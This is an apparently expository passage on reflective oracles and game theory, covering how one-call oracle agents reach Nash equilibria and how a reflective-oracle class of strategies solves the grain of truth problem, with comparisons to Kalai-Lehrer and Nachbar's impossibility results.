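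Here flip(r) outputs 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. E runs each counterfactual world once and takes the difference in utility, which lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving turns that difference into a probability. The agent is A = O(E, 1/2).

Suppose $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

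Fallenstein and colleagues prove that A maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2):

1. Let U(1) and U(0) be the expected utilities of W_A(1) and W_A(0). The expected difference equals the difference of the expectations, so P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.
2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when U(1) > U(0), and below 1/2 exactly when U(1) < U(0).
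3. The agent's action is the oracle's answer. So reflectivity on (E, 1/2) requires the agent to take action 1 whenever U(1) > U(0) and action 0 whenever U(1) < U(0), which is what maximising expected utility means.

If the two actions are equally good, neither condition constrains the answer and the agent may randomise.

The proof assumes that W_A(0) and W_A(1) halt with probability one and return outcomes listed in the table. This can hold even when the world contains other agents of this kind, since each of them makes one call and stops. The agent never runs E, just as the binary search for a program's completion never runs the program. If action 1 is better by only one part in a billion, P(E = 1) still exceeds 1/2 by half a billionth, so the oracle returns 1 every time. No finite number of sample runs could give the same certainty.

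With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then compares action 2 with whichever it chose, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that mixes evenly makes all three actions equally good. An agent that also mixes evenly first chooses rock or paper with probability 1/2 each, then switches to scissors with probability 1/3.

Fallenstein and colleagues remark that extra actions do not substantially change the analysis. The agent still maximises utility if the oracle is reflective, but it can now also do so when the oracle answers some queries wrongly. For example, if three actions have utilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the oracle can get the comparison between the first two wrong and the agent will still choose the third.

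### Several agents in one world

Now let the world program be F(A₁, …, Aₙ), where F takes one action from each of n agents and returns an outcome. Agent i's counterfactual world puts a chosen action in the i-th place and runs the other agents' programs to fill the other places. Each agent has its own utility table and comparison program Eᵢ, and acts by calling O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

The programs refer to each other in a circle, since E₁ contains A₂, which refers to E₂, which contains A₁, which refers to E₁. Kleene's theorem allows this. Running them does not cause an infinite loop, because E₁ runs A₂, which makes one oracle call and halts.

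Let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). The payoffs are the expected utilities of F's outcomes. In a Nash equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability maximises that player's expected payoff against the others' strategies. Because the oracle calls are independent, the other players follow exactly their mixed strategies in player i's counterfactual world, so the single-agent proof applies to each player.

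Every reflective oracle is reflective on these n queries, so agents that use one always play an equilibrium. Conversely, suppose a game has rational payoffs and F returns only the players' actions. Given any equilibrium, we can fix the oracle's answer to each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) to be 1 with probability sᵢ. The comparison programs make no other oracle calls, so these answers determine how they behave, and by the equivalence the answers are correct. The existence theorem holds even when some answers are fixed in advance, so there is an oracle that keeps these answers and is reflective on all other queries. If F also called the oracle about other programs, the oracle's remaining answers could change the payoffs, and the chosen strategies might no longer be an equilibrium.

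The result has the limits of causal decision theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two of these agents defect even if they are identical copies, because each agent's counterfactuals change its own action but hold the copy's oracle call fixed. The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* examines whether agents with such an oracle can do better than Nash equilibrium. In the same year, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that two standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an idealised decision procedure that artificial systems could approximate.

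### Uneven Matching Pennies

In a modified version of Matching Pennies, Matcher gets 1 if both players choose heads and 1/2 if both choose tails. Mismatcher gets 1 if the choices differ, and the loser gets 0. Heads is action 1, and Matcher and Mismatcher play it with probabilities m and q, respectively.

Matcher expects a payoff of q from heads and (1 − q)/2 from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability (3q + 1)/4. Mismatcher expects a payoff of 1 − m from heads and m from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − m.

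If q were above 1/3, Matcher's program would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to make Matcher always play heads. Mismatcher's program would then always output 0, so Mismatcher would always play tails, which contradicts q > 1/3. If q were below 1/3, Matcher would always play tails and Mismatcher would always play heads, another contradiction. So q = 1/3. Mismatcher therefore randomises, which it does only if its program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so m = 1/2.

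Both comparison programs then output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. For Matcher's program, we can check this by listing what happens when it runs its two counterfactual worlds, each with a separate call by Mismatcher:

| Mismatcher's move when Matcher plays heads | Mismatcher's move when Matcher plays tails | Probability | Matcher's two utilities | Chance that E outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
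| heads | heads | 1/9 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| heads | tails | 2/9 | 1 and 1/2 | 3/4 |
| tails | heads | 2/9 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 |
| tails | tails | 4/9 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the last column adds up to 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/2.

Changing Matcher's payoff changes only Mismatcher's behaviour. In the even game, both players choose heads half the time. Here Matcher still does, but Mismatcher chooses heads with probability 1/3. Heads is now worth more to Matcher, so Mismatcher has to play it less often to keep Matcher indifferent. Mismatcher makes one oracle call about which of its own actions is better, without aiming to keep Matcher indifferent, and 1/3 is the only probability that makes all the oracle's answers consistent.

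### A game with three equilibria

If we give both players Matcher's payoffs, the result is a coordination game. Each gets 1 if both choose heads, 1/2 if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. Each player's comparison program now outputs 1 with probability (3q + 1)/4, where q is the other player's probability of heads. There are three consistent solutions:

| Probability of heads, for each player | Chance that each comparison program outputs 1 | Oracle's answer to both queries | Expected payoff to each player |
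|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | must be 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/4 | must be 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | may be random, and is 1 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |

There are no other solutions. If one player's probability of heads is above 1/3, the other must always choose heads, and then the first must as well. If the probability is below 1/3, both must always choose tails by the same reasoning.

Each row has a different reflective oracle, but the agents' programs are the same in all three. An oracle that makes both players choose tails gives each of them half the payoff they could have had, yet it is as reflective as the others. Each agent still does the best it can given the other's behaviour. As Wyeth and colleagues put it, the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. Classical game theory usually leaves the choice among equilibria open, whereas here the oracle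 determines it. The construction gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium over another.

One can try to narrow the choice with stricter conditions. *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop where Jessica Taylor and five others adapted trembling-hand equilibrium, which roughly requires strategies to remain rational when every player has a tiny chance of acting at random. In their version, the oracle calls are slightly noisy, and the oracle must be a limit of reflective oracles for the noisy programs as the noise disappears.

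Suppose two players each get 1 if both press a button, and nothing otherwise. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to press, because a player who presses alone gains nothing. In this equilibrium, each comparison program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer "don't press". With any noise, the other player sometimes presses, the probability rises above 1/2, and the oracle must answer "press". Requiring equilibria to survive small amounts of noise rules out none of the three in the coordination game.

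Which equilibrium the agents play also depends on how their programs are written. In a game where both players win only if they choose differently, one equilibrium has the first player choosing heads and the second tails, and another has the reverse. The oracle can produce either because the players make different queries. If their queries were identical, they would have to choose heads with equal probability, which would leave only the equilibrium where both flip fair coins.

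### Randomising without deciding to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes a mixed strategy as a player deliberately randomising between its actions. The one-call agent does not do this. Its program contains no coin flip and would be the same if one action were clearly better. The comparison program does contain a coin flip, but the agent does not run that program. All the randomness in the agent's behaviour comes from the oracle, whose answer is random only when the actions are equally good.

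This partly answers an old puzzle. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), a comment on a paper by Edward McClennen, discusses games whose only equilibrium is mixed. A strategy is self-ratifying if a player who knows that it is adopting the strategy still thinks that no other has better prospects. In such a game, the equilibrium mixture is the only self-ratifying strategy, but it is only weakly self-ratifying, because a player who adopts it considers every other mixture of the same actions equally good. Gibbard found it strange that a theory should then require one particular mixture.

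Gibbard suggested that perhaps no player needs to adopt the mixture. Dick may not know whether he faces a Jane who will choose A or one who will choose B, and if his probabilities for the two are right, the beliefs are in equilibrium even though neither player randomises. Gibbard said he did not know how to work this out in a fully satisfactory way. In the oracle construction the probabilities are real chances, and Matcher's beliefs about Mismatcher are correct because the same oracle answers Matcher's query and determines Mismatcher's behaviour. No player has to pick a particular mixture, but the oracle must still randomise in the right proportions, so the oddity Gibbard noticed now applies to the oracle.

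Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition with an earlier justification of mixed equilibria by James Joyce and Gibbard, in which an action is ratifiable if it still maximises causal expected utility after the agent updates on the evidence that it is taking that action. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies can predict the other. If Matcher plays heads, that is evidence that Mismatcher has predicted heads and will play tails, so Matcher would rather have played tails. Playing tails fails for the same reason, but flipping a coin is ratifiable. The one-call agent compares its actions while holding the other players' probabilities fixed, without updating on its own choice. Those probabilities already fit its behaviour because the oracle is reflective.

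Self-ratifying choices do not always exist, even with randomisation. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) proves that one exists if randomising does not itself lower the agent's utility and if the evidence provided by a mixture is the weighted average of the evidence provided by its parts. It also gives an example that violates the condition on evidence. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in one of two boxes, red or blue. It picks the box it expects the agent not to choose, or the red box if it expects the agent to randomise. An agent sure to choose red would prefer blue, and any other agent would prefer to choose red for certain, so no choice is self-ratifying.

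A reflective oracle always exists, so this predictor cannot be a program that uses one. It would have to distinguish an agent that is certain to choose red from one that is almost certain to. Suppose it queries the oracle on whether the agent chooses red with probability above 0.99, and puts the money in the blue box if the answer is yes and in the red box if it is no. If the agent were certain to choose red, the answer would be yes and blue would be better. If it were certain to choose blue, the answer would be no and red would be better. The agent must therefore be indifferent, which requires the oracle to answer yes half the time. The oracle may do this only if the agent chooses red with probability exactly 0.99. A threshold of 1 doesn't work either, since the oracle may answer at random when the agent is certain to choose red. The oracle guarantees a consistent choice partly by limiting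 what the environment can detect about the agent.

Nobody can predict the oracle's random answers, because oracle calls are independent. This matters too because, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, modelling an undecided agent's act as a matter of chance becomes implausible if someone can predict how the chance process will turn out.

The workshop participants also considered the same agents with an oracle whose answers can be correlated, and found a weaker condition that they called a joint Nash equilibrium. Each player takes account of correlations among the other players' actions but ignores any correlation with its own, because its counterfactual world changes only its own action. In ordinary Matching Pennies, suppose the correlated oracle makes both coins show heads half the time and tails the other half. Mismatcher loses every round, but the condition still holds because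 its comparison program rates heads and tails as equally good against an opponent that plays each half the time. If the calls were independent, Mismatcher would win half the rounds with the same probabilities.

### What the agents know before they play

The agents get these results with full information about the game. Player i's comparison program contains F, which specifies how actions lead to outcomes, and the programs of all the other agents. Those programs refer to comparison programs that contain the other players' utility tables. The players also share one oracle, and whether that is a fair assumption depends on what the construction is meant to explain.

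The world program can represent some uncertainty by drawing one of several hypotheses at random. But an agent of this kind takes no input, so it cannot use evidence to revise the probabilities of those hypotheses. If its description of an opponent is wrong, it chooses the best reply to the wrong program, and would do so however often the game was repeated.

In this respect the agents are less special than the players of classical game theory, because nobody has to list them. Someone still has to mark the agent's own output in the world program, since the equation between W and W_A doesn't determine the counterfactual world. If the agent in the first example always takes the $20, W_A(1) could return any amount and the equation would still hold.

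Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2015 work covered only stage games, the single rounds that make up repeated games, and did not address the grain of truth problem. They also object that Nash equilibrium is not a Bayesian standard of optimal play, since it is unclear why players should learn any particular equilibrium. In the coordination game, if the oracle favours heads, both agents choose heads from the first move, though neither has observed anything that would lead it to expect this. To reach an equilibrium by learning, players would need strategies that depend on the history of play and priors that meet the grain of truth condition.

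## Building a class of strategies that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players who repeat the same game forever can learn to play an equilibrium, provided that each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use. The theorem does not show how to construct such beliefs, which is hard because players' beliefs about each other lead to a regress.

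The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that, when players spread their beliefs over the class, their best responses to those beliefs also belong to it. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, it took 22 years to find a sizeable class with this property, and that class relies on a reflective oracle.

### What Kalai and Lehrer proved

The theorem has these conditions:

- The players repeat one game infinitely often and discount future payoffs.
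- Each player knows its own payoffs. It need not know anyone else's.
- Each player sees every action that the others take (perfect monitoring).
- Each player has a separate belief about each opponent, and treats the opponents' choices in a round as independent given the history.
- Each player's strategy maximises its expected utility given its beliefs.
- Anything that has positive probability under the actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. This condition is called absolute continuity, and the grain of truth condition implies it.

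Then, for every ε above zero, with probability one there is a round after which the probabilities of future histories are close to those that an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would produce. The 1990 working-paper version of *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* states the two-player case directly in terms of a grain of truth.

A belief spread over many strategies is equivalent to a single mixed strategy. In the earlier example, a player who gave 0.8 to "fair coin" and 0.2 to "always heads" forecast heads with probability 0.6, then 2/3 after one head, and so on. Playing heads with these probabilities is a strategy, so we can treat a belief about an opponent as a strategy that the opponent might be following.

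The same example shows why beliefs come to match play. Suppose the opponent really does always play heads. The belief gives any run of heads a probability of at least 0.2, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. That probability is also the product of the forecasts made in each round. If the product can never fall below 0.2, the forecast can be 0.9 or lower in at most 15 rounds, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 0.185. (In fact it takes five rounds.)

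If the opponent randomises, we compare the probability that its strategy gives to the history so far with the probability that the belief gives. When the actual strategy has prior weight w, the ratio of the first probability to the second never exceeds 1/w. But this ratio tends to grow whenever the forecasts are wrong, so they can't go on being wrong by much. The same argument works if we treat each block of, say, fifty rounds as one long round. Forecasts for long stretches of the future therefore also become accurate, which is enough for a player who discounts the future.

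However, accurate forecasts cover only what actually happens. Suppose two players cooperate in every round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because each expects the other to punish a defection forever. If one of them would forgive, the other could gain by defecting now and then, but never finds this out. Their strategies are not an equilibrium, although their play is the same as in an equilibrium where the punishment is real. This is why the theorem's conclusion is about play rather than strategies.

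Roughly, in the matching equilibrium the players follow the actual play, and whenever one departs from it, the others respond as that player expected them to. This requires perfect monitoring, so that the others can see who departed, and independent beliefs, so that the expected responses form separate strategies, one for each opponent. The departing player must also know its own payoffs, or it could be wrong about what the departure would earn even if the others responded as it expected.

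### Grim triggers

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example of a class that contains its own best responses, and both later papers discuss it. Two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each round's payoffs count 0.9 times as much as those of the round before, so for each player, mutual cooperation forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and mutual defection forever is worth 10.

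The class consists of grim triggers. The strategy g_k cooperates for the first k rounds and then defects forever, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects from then on. So g_0 always defects, and g_∞ never defects first.

Every best response to a belief over this class is in the class. As long as both players cooperate, there is only one possible history of each length, so a player only has to plan when to stop cooperating. Once either player has defected, every opponent in the class defects for ever, and the best reply is to do the same. The resulting strategy is a grim trigger, so it belongs to the class.

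Which trigger is best depends on the prior. Suppose a player gives probability p to g_5, which defects from round 6 onwards, and nearly all the rest to g_∞, with a sliver for every other member. By round 5, the two plans worth comparing are:

- Defect now. This earns 5, then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.
- Cooperate until the opponent defects. This earns 3 now. If the opponent is g_5, the player then gets 0 in round 6 and 1 per round after that, worth 9 as of round 6. If it is g_∞, cooperation continues, worth 30. The total is 3 + 0.9 × (9p + 30(1 − p)) = 30 − 18.9p.

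Cooperating is better if p is below about 0.847. With p = 0.5, the best response is g_∞, and two players with this prior cooperate for ever. With p = 0.9 it is g_4, so both defect from round 5. Each was nearly certain that the other would still cooperate in that round, but each had also given g_4 a small probability, so both can still update by Bayes's rule. From then on both correctly forecast permanent defection. Both cases end in a Nash equilibrium, the first with endless cooperation backed by the triggers and the second with endless defection. The four rounds of cooperation in the second case are not part of an equilibrium, because a player who knew that the other would defect in round 5 would have defected in round 4, for 14 instead of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

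Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. Leike and colleagues observe that adding it to the class breaks the property. To see how, suppose a player gives probability 0.8 to g_0 and 0.2 to tit-for-tat, apart from slivers. The discounted payoffs are:

| Plan | Against g_0 | Against tit-for-tat | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 10.8 |
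| Play g_∞ or tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Defect in round 1, then cooperate if the opponent cooperated in round 1, otherwise keep defecting | 10 | 29.3 | 13.86 |

The last plan is the best response. Defecting in the first round does no harm against g_0, and it loses little against tit-for-tat, which retaliates once and then cooperates again. But no grim trigger goes back to cooperating after it has defected, and tit-for-tat does not open with a defection, so the plan is outside the enlarged class. We could add it, but then a player would have to consider opponents who use it, and the best response to them may be yet another strategy. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

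### Classes that are too small or too large

The problem always has a trivial solution, in which each player's class contains only that player's strategy from a given Nash equilibrium. Each class then contains a best response to the other players' strategies, but the players have nothing to learn.

At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior gives positive probability to every strategy in it. A prior can do this for only countably many strategies. With two actions, there are uncountably many strategies even among those that ignore the opponent and never randomise, since each infinite sequence of zeros and ones is one of them.

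A diagonal argument gives the same result. For any belief about an opponent, there is a contrarian strategy that in each round plays the action the belief rates less likely. After t rounds, the belief has given these actions a probability of at most 1/2^t, while the strategy itself gives them probability 1. So no belief gives every strategy's play at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the strategy itself gives it.

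The class of strategies that ordinary programs can compute is countable, so a mixture can give each member a positive weight. But this mixture isn't computable. If it were, a version of the contrarian would be computable too, and the class would contain a strategy that the mixture fails to cover. Because the mixture isn't computable, a player who holds it as its belief may have a best response outside the class, and its opponents' beliefs would give that response no weight.

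What we want is a countable class with a dominant mixture among its own members, and with best responses to that mixture among its members too. A dominant mixture is a strategy that gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that any given member gives it. (The probability a strategy gives to a history is the product of the probabilities it gives to its own actions along the way.)

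### Enumerating the programs and mixing them

Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, fix one reflective oracle and build their class from it. The version for strategies goes as follows.

The construction lists all probabilistic programs that can call the oracle, as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each takes a history as input and may output an action. Some never halt, and some output something that is not an action.

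The oracle's completion then turns every program on the list into a strategy. This removes the need to pick out the programs that always halt, which no program can do. Completed strategies don't need a stronger oracle, because a program can sample from them with the binary search described earlier.

The mixture gives each strategy a positive weight, most simply 1/2^k for the k-th program's strategy. These weights sum to one and are computable, so a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts to any precision and sample from them. The mixture is therefore in the class.

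This is less straightforward for the priors that theorists of universal prediction prefer, which give a program weight 1/2^K, where K is the length of its shortest description. An algorithm can search for shorter descriptions, so its estimates of each weight rise towards the true value, but it can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest. The weights also sum to less than one. A forecast divides the mixture's probability of the history plus one more action by its probability of the history alone. If both probabilities can be approximated only from below, the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall, but the sampling method needs estimates that only rise.

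Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a program Q that consults the oracle about itself. Q obtains its own description by Kleene's theorem. Given a history, it outputs action a with probability

Σ w_π × π(history) × π(a | history) / ζ(history)

where the sum runs over all strategies π in the class, w_π is the weight of π, and ζ is the strategy that results from completing Q. So Q divides by its own completed probability for the history. It can estimate that number to any precision by binary search, and the rest of the expression only needs estimates that rise. Q calls the oracle about its own behaviour on shorter histories but never runs itself, so no regress starts.

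Suppose there were only two strategies, a fair coin with weight 0.5 and "always heads" with weight 0.25. In round 1, Q outputs heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5 and tails with probability 0.25. It runs for ever with the remaining probability of 0.25, which the oracle divides between heads and tails. Suppose this makes the probability of heads 0.6. After one head, Q outputs heads with probability (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25)/0.6 = 0.625 and tails with probability about 0.208. The oracle can divide the remaining sixth in any proportion, so ζ gives two heads in a row a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375. This lower bound equals the probability under the unnormalised mixture, to which "always heads" contributes 0.25.

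The general proof has the same form. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so the probability ζ gives to a history extended by one action is at least ζ(history) times the expression above. Multiplying by ζ(history) cancels the division, leaving the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the strategies give to the longer history. That sum is at least w_π times the probability that any single π gives. So ζ is a member of the class and dominates it. The weights need not sum to one, because completion supplies the missing probability.

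### Settling ties with one oracle call

A player with the belief ζ about each opponent needs the value of each action, meaning the expected discounted payoff if it plays that action now and plays optimally afterwards. A program can estimate this by looking ahead a fixed number of rounds, averaging over what the opponents might do and choosing the player's best action at each turn. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the next 50 rounds accounts for at most about 0.5 per cent of the greatest possible total. Looking far enough ahead gives the value to any precision.

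If the program keeps refining the estimates until it can tell which action is better, it will never choose between two actions that are exactly equally good. It also can't stop after a thousand matching digits, because the next digit might differ.

So, like the one-call agent in a single game, a player with two actions makes one oracle call to compare their values given the history so far, and takes the answer as its action. If the values tie, the oracle may randomise, and either action is optimal.

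This procedure is a program that calls the oracle and always halts, so it is on the list of programs and its strategy is in the class. ζ is fixed before any player is, so the construction is not circular. Each player responds to ζ, which already gives positive weight to every strategy that responds to it in this way. Leike and colleagues prove that the best response is in the class for every prior of the kind just described.

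They also note that there is always an optimal strategy that never randomises, such as one that settles every tie in favour of heads. Typically no program with the oracle can follow such a strategy, because the program would have to recognise ties. A player restricted to this class therefore often has to randomise, which a Bayesian player ordinarily has no reason to do.

Both papers also consider players who know each other's strategies from the start. For any computable game, including games with many rounds, they construct programs that refer to one another and are best responses to each other, even after histories that never occur. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium. Players who believed the others would use these strategies would immediately satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but again without learning anything.

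### What a small prior weight is worth

Dominance gives a numerical limit on a player's forecasting error. Suppose the player forecasts heads with probability f in some round, and the opponent plays heads with probability p. The usual measure of error is relative entropy, p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)), measured in nats. If the opponent is certain to play heads and the forecast is 0.5, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the opponent flips a fair coin and the forecast is 0.6, the error is about 0.02 nats.

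Let the opponent's strategy π have weight 1/1000 in ζ:

1. For every history, ζ(history) ≥ π(history)/1000.
2. So ln(π(history)/ζ(history)) is never more than ln 1000, which is about 6.9.
3. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each round, and the expected value of each term is the expected error in that round.
4. The expected errors over the whole of an infinite game therefore add up to at most 6.9 nats.

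On average, then, the error exceeds 0.1 nats in at most 69 rounds. A weight of one in a million only doubles the limit, to 13.8 nats, so the limit stays small even if a player is very unsure at the start. With several opponents, the total limit is the sum of the limits for each.

The limit also applies to the contrarian. A player can use one oracle call to find out whether ζ gives heads a probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite, so this contrarian is a member of the class. Suppose its weight is 1/1000. In any round where the forecast differs from 1/2, the contrarian is certain to take the action that ζ rated less likely, so the error is more than 0.69 nats. The limit therefore allows fewer than ten such rounds on average. In all other rounds, the forecast must be exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomise. The paradox that ruled out the class of all strategies now only restricts the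 oracle's answers, and every reflective oracle meets this restriction.

Repeated Matching Pennies works the same way. Suppose both players care only about the current round and each gives the other's strategy weight 1/1000. Matcher plays the side it thinks Mismatcher is more likely to play, and Mismatcher plays the side it thinks Matcher is less likely to play. A player whose forecast differs from 1/2 is therefore certain to choose a particular side. In any round where this happens, at least one player gave probability 1/2 or less to something the other was certain to do, so its prediction loss is at least 0.69 nats. Each player's total expected loss is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, so there are fewer than 20 such rounds on average.

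In all other rounds both forecasts are exactly 1/2, so both players are indifferent and the oracle determines what they do. Any bias in its answers also counts as forecasting error, so the bias has to fade. The players end up choosing as if by fair coin flips, although neither is trying to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues report the corresponding result for players who discount the future steeply.

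### The weak and strong forms, and what the 2016 paper left unproved

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two versions of the grain of truth property. Both require the class to contain the player's best response. The weak version also requires absolute continuity, meaning that anything the actual game and opponents can produce has positive probability under the player's beliefs. The strong version requires the beliefs to be an explicit mixture that gives positive weight to every combination of game and opponents' strategies in the class, including the actual one.

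The strong version implies the weak one, but the weak one does not imply the strong one. Suppose an opponent flips a fair coin, and a player expects heads in round t with probability 1/2 + 1/(4t). These forecasts approach 1/2 fast enough for absolute continuity, but the player's belief puts no positive prior weight on the fair coin. After a run of 100 tails, the opponent's strategy gives the history about 18 times the probability that the belief gives it, and after 10,000 tails about 177 times. Under the strong version, this ratio could never exceed one over the prior weight on the opponent's strategy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only the weak version. The strong one matters when the players do not know which game they are in.

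The class in the 2016 paper consists of environments, which can contain other players. Leike and colleagues proved that the mixture over this class belongs to it and that computing the optimal strategies requires only the oracle. They stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian players in a repeated game, provided all players know the game and know that the others are Bayesian.

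According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, that paper neither proved the claim nor explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the theorem requires. Its convergence proof was for unknown games, in which the players use Thompson sampling instead of the purely Bayesian strategies of Kalai and Lehrer. Players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, since ζ covers strategies of every kind in the class, sensible or not, but the opponents do have to best respond to their own beliefs.

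Wyeth and colleagues prove a theorem about computable, infinitely repeated games in which every player holds the belief ζ about each opponent and plays a best response computed with the oracle. Each of these responses is in the class, so the probability that ζ gives to any sequence of an opponent's actions is at least a fixed fraction of its probability under that opponent's actual strategy. Multiplying these fractions over a player's opponents shows that the actual play is absolutely continuous with respect to that player's beliefs. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, for every ε above zero, play therefore eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability one.

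This conclusion is weaker than the one in the 2016 paper, where Leike and colleagues wrote that every player's strategy eventually becomes an ε-best response to the others' actual strategies. A player that wrongly expects to be punished for defecting can fail forever to play an ε-best response, even though play looks like an equilibrium throughout. This can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the opponent is secretly forgiving.

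The later paper has had little outside scrutiny. The manuscript is dated September 2024 and went online as a preprint in August 2025. In a forum post, *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth described it as in effect the journal version of the 2016 paper, though not yet published in a journal because peer review is slow. That description was unchanged in June 2026, and no published version seems to have appeared. The post includes one correction, that the proof of a theorem about sampling should not mention access to the oracle. The theorem is about ordinary programs, so this looks like a wording error, and it does not affect the construction of ζ.

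### Between the computable and the limit-computable

With any reflective oracle, the class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute to any precision. It also contains ζ, which no ordinary program can compute, by the argument about the computable contrarian.

The upper limit depends on the oracle. If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every strategy in the class, including ζ and the best responses. Leike and colleagues consider this important because it means the solution can be approximated. With an oracle that encodes the answers to the halting problem, like the one described earlier, the class contains strategies that are not limit-computable.

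Even with a limit-computable oracle, the class leaves out some limit-computable strategies. One example, for two actions, plays in round t an action to which the t-th strategy on the list gives probability 0.6 or less. At least one action always meets this condition. A program can find such an action in the limit by starting with either one and switching whenever its estimate of the current action's probability rises above 0.6. The estimates converge, so the program switches only finitely many times. The resulting strategy plays its chosen action with probability 1, so it differs from the t-th strategy in round t, for every t, and appears nowhere on the list.

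## Testing the construction against impossibility theorems and unknown games

A class of strategies that contains its own best responses seems to do what published theorems rule out. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 papers that in many repeated games, no beliefs can be accurate, broad and compatible with optimal play at once. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that rational players who are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs may never learn to predict each other. If these proofs and the construction are all correct, the reflective-oracle class must violate an assumption of each theorem. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem also assumes that the players know the game, and without that assumption Bayesian players can fail even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

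### What Nachbar proved

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), the working version of his 1997 paper, Nachbar asked whether players who optimise and keep an open mind must learn to play an equilibrium. In his example, two players repeat Matching Pennies, and each gives positive probability to three strategies: flipping a fair coin, always playing heads and always playing tails. If the opponent uses one of these strategies, a player's forecasts become accurate.

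But none of the three is a best response to such beliefs. Suppose both players happen to play heads in the first round. Both now think heads more likely than tails, so Matcher plays heads again and Mismatcher plays tails. Matcher had already ruled out "always tails" and now rules out "always heads", so it is certain that it faces a fair coin. Since it thinks both sides equally good, it can keep playing heads. If it does, Mismatcher keeps playing tails, and Matcher loses every round from the second onwards, while forecasting a 0.5 chance of heads in every round from the third onwards.

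In the published version, Nachbar (1997) showed that this is typical of many repeated games. Players who optimise against suitably diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent had ruled out. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a draft of the 2005 paper, gives the more general theorem. It concerns a class of strategies for each player, which we can think of as the strategies that the opponent takes seriously. In the four-part form that Wyeth and colleagues use, the conditions are roughly these:

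- **Learnability.** Whichever strategies in the class the players use, each player's forecasts for the next round become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If a strategy is in the class, so are its trivial variants, such as the strategy that does the same calculation and then swaps heads and tails. What is available to one player is also available to the other.
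- **Purity.** There is a fixed number ξ above zero such that every strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only ever takes actions that the original takes with probability above ξ.
- **Consistency.** For every ε above zero, the class contains an ε-best response to the player's beliefs, which must stay within ε of the best after every history that the player considers possible.

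Nachbar justifies purity by arguing that randomising makes a strategy more complicated, so anyone who considers a randomising strategy possible should also allow for a simpler one that chooses among the same actions by a fixed rule.

Whether the theorem covers a game depends partly on two payoffs for each player: the most the player can guarantee with a single fixed action, and the least an opponent's mixed strategy can hold the player to if the player replies optimally. In Matching Pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, these are 0 and 1/2. If the first is lower than the second for both players, as in this game, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, the four conditions conflict however patient the players are. In any other game, they conflict for sufficiently impatient players if neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as every other, whatever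 the opponent does). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant and both payoffs equal the payoff from mutual defection, so the theorem does not rule out Kalai and Lehrer's class of grim triggers, which are all deterministic.

### The evil twin

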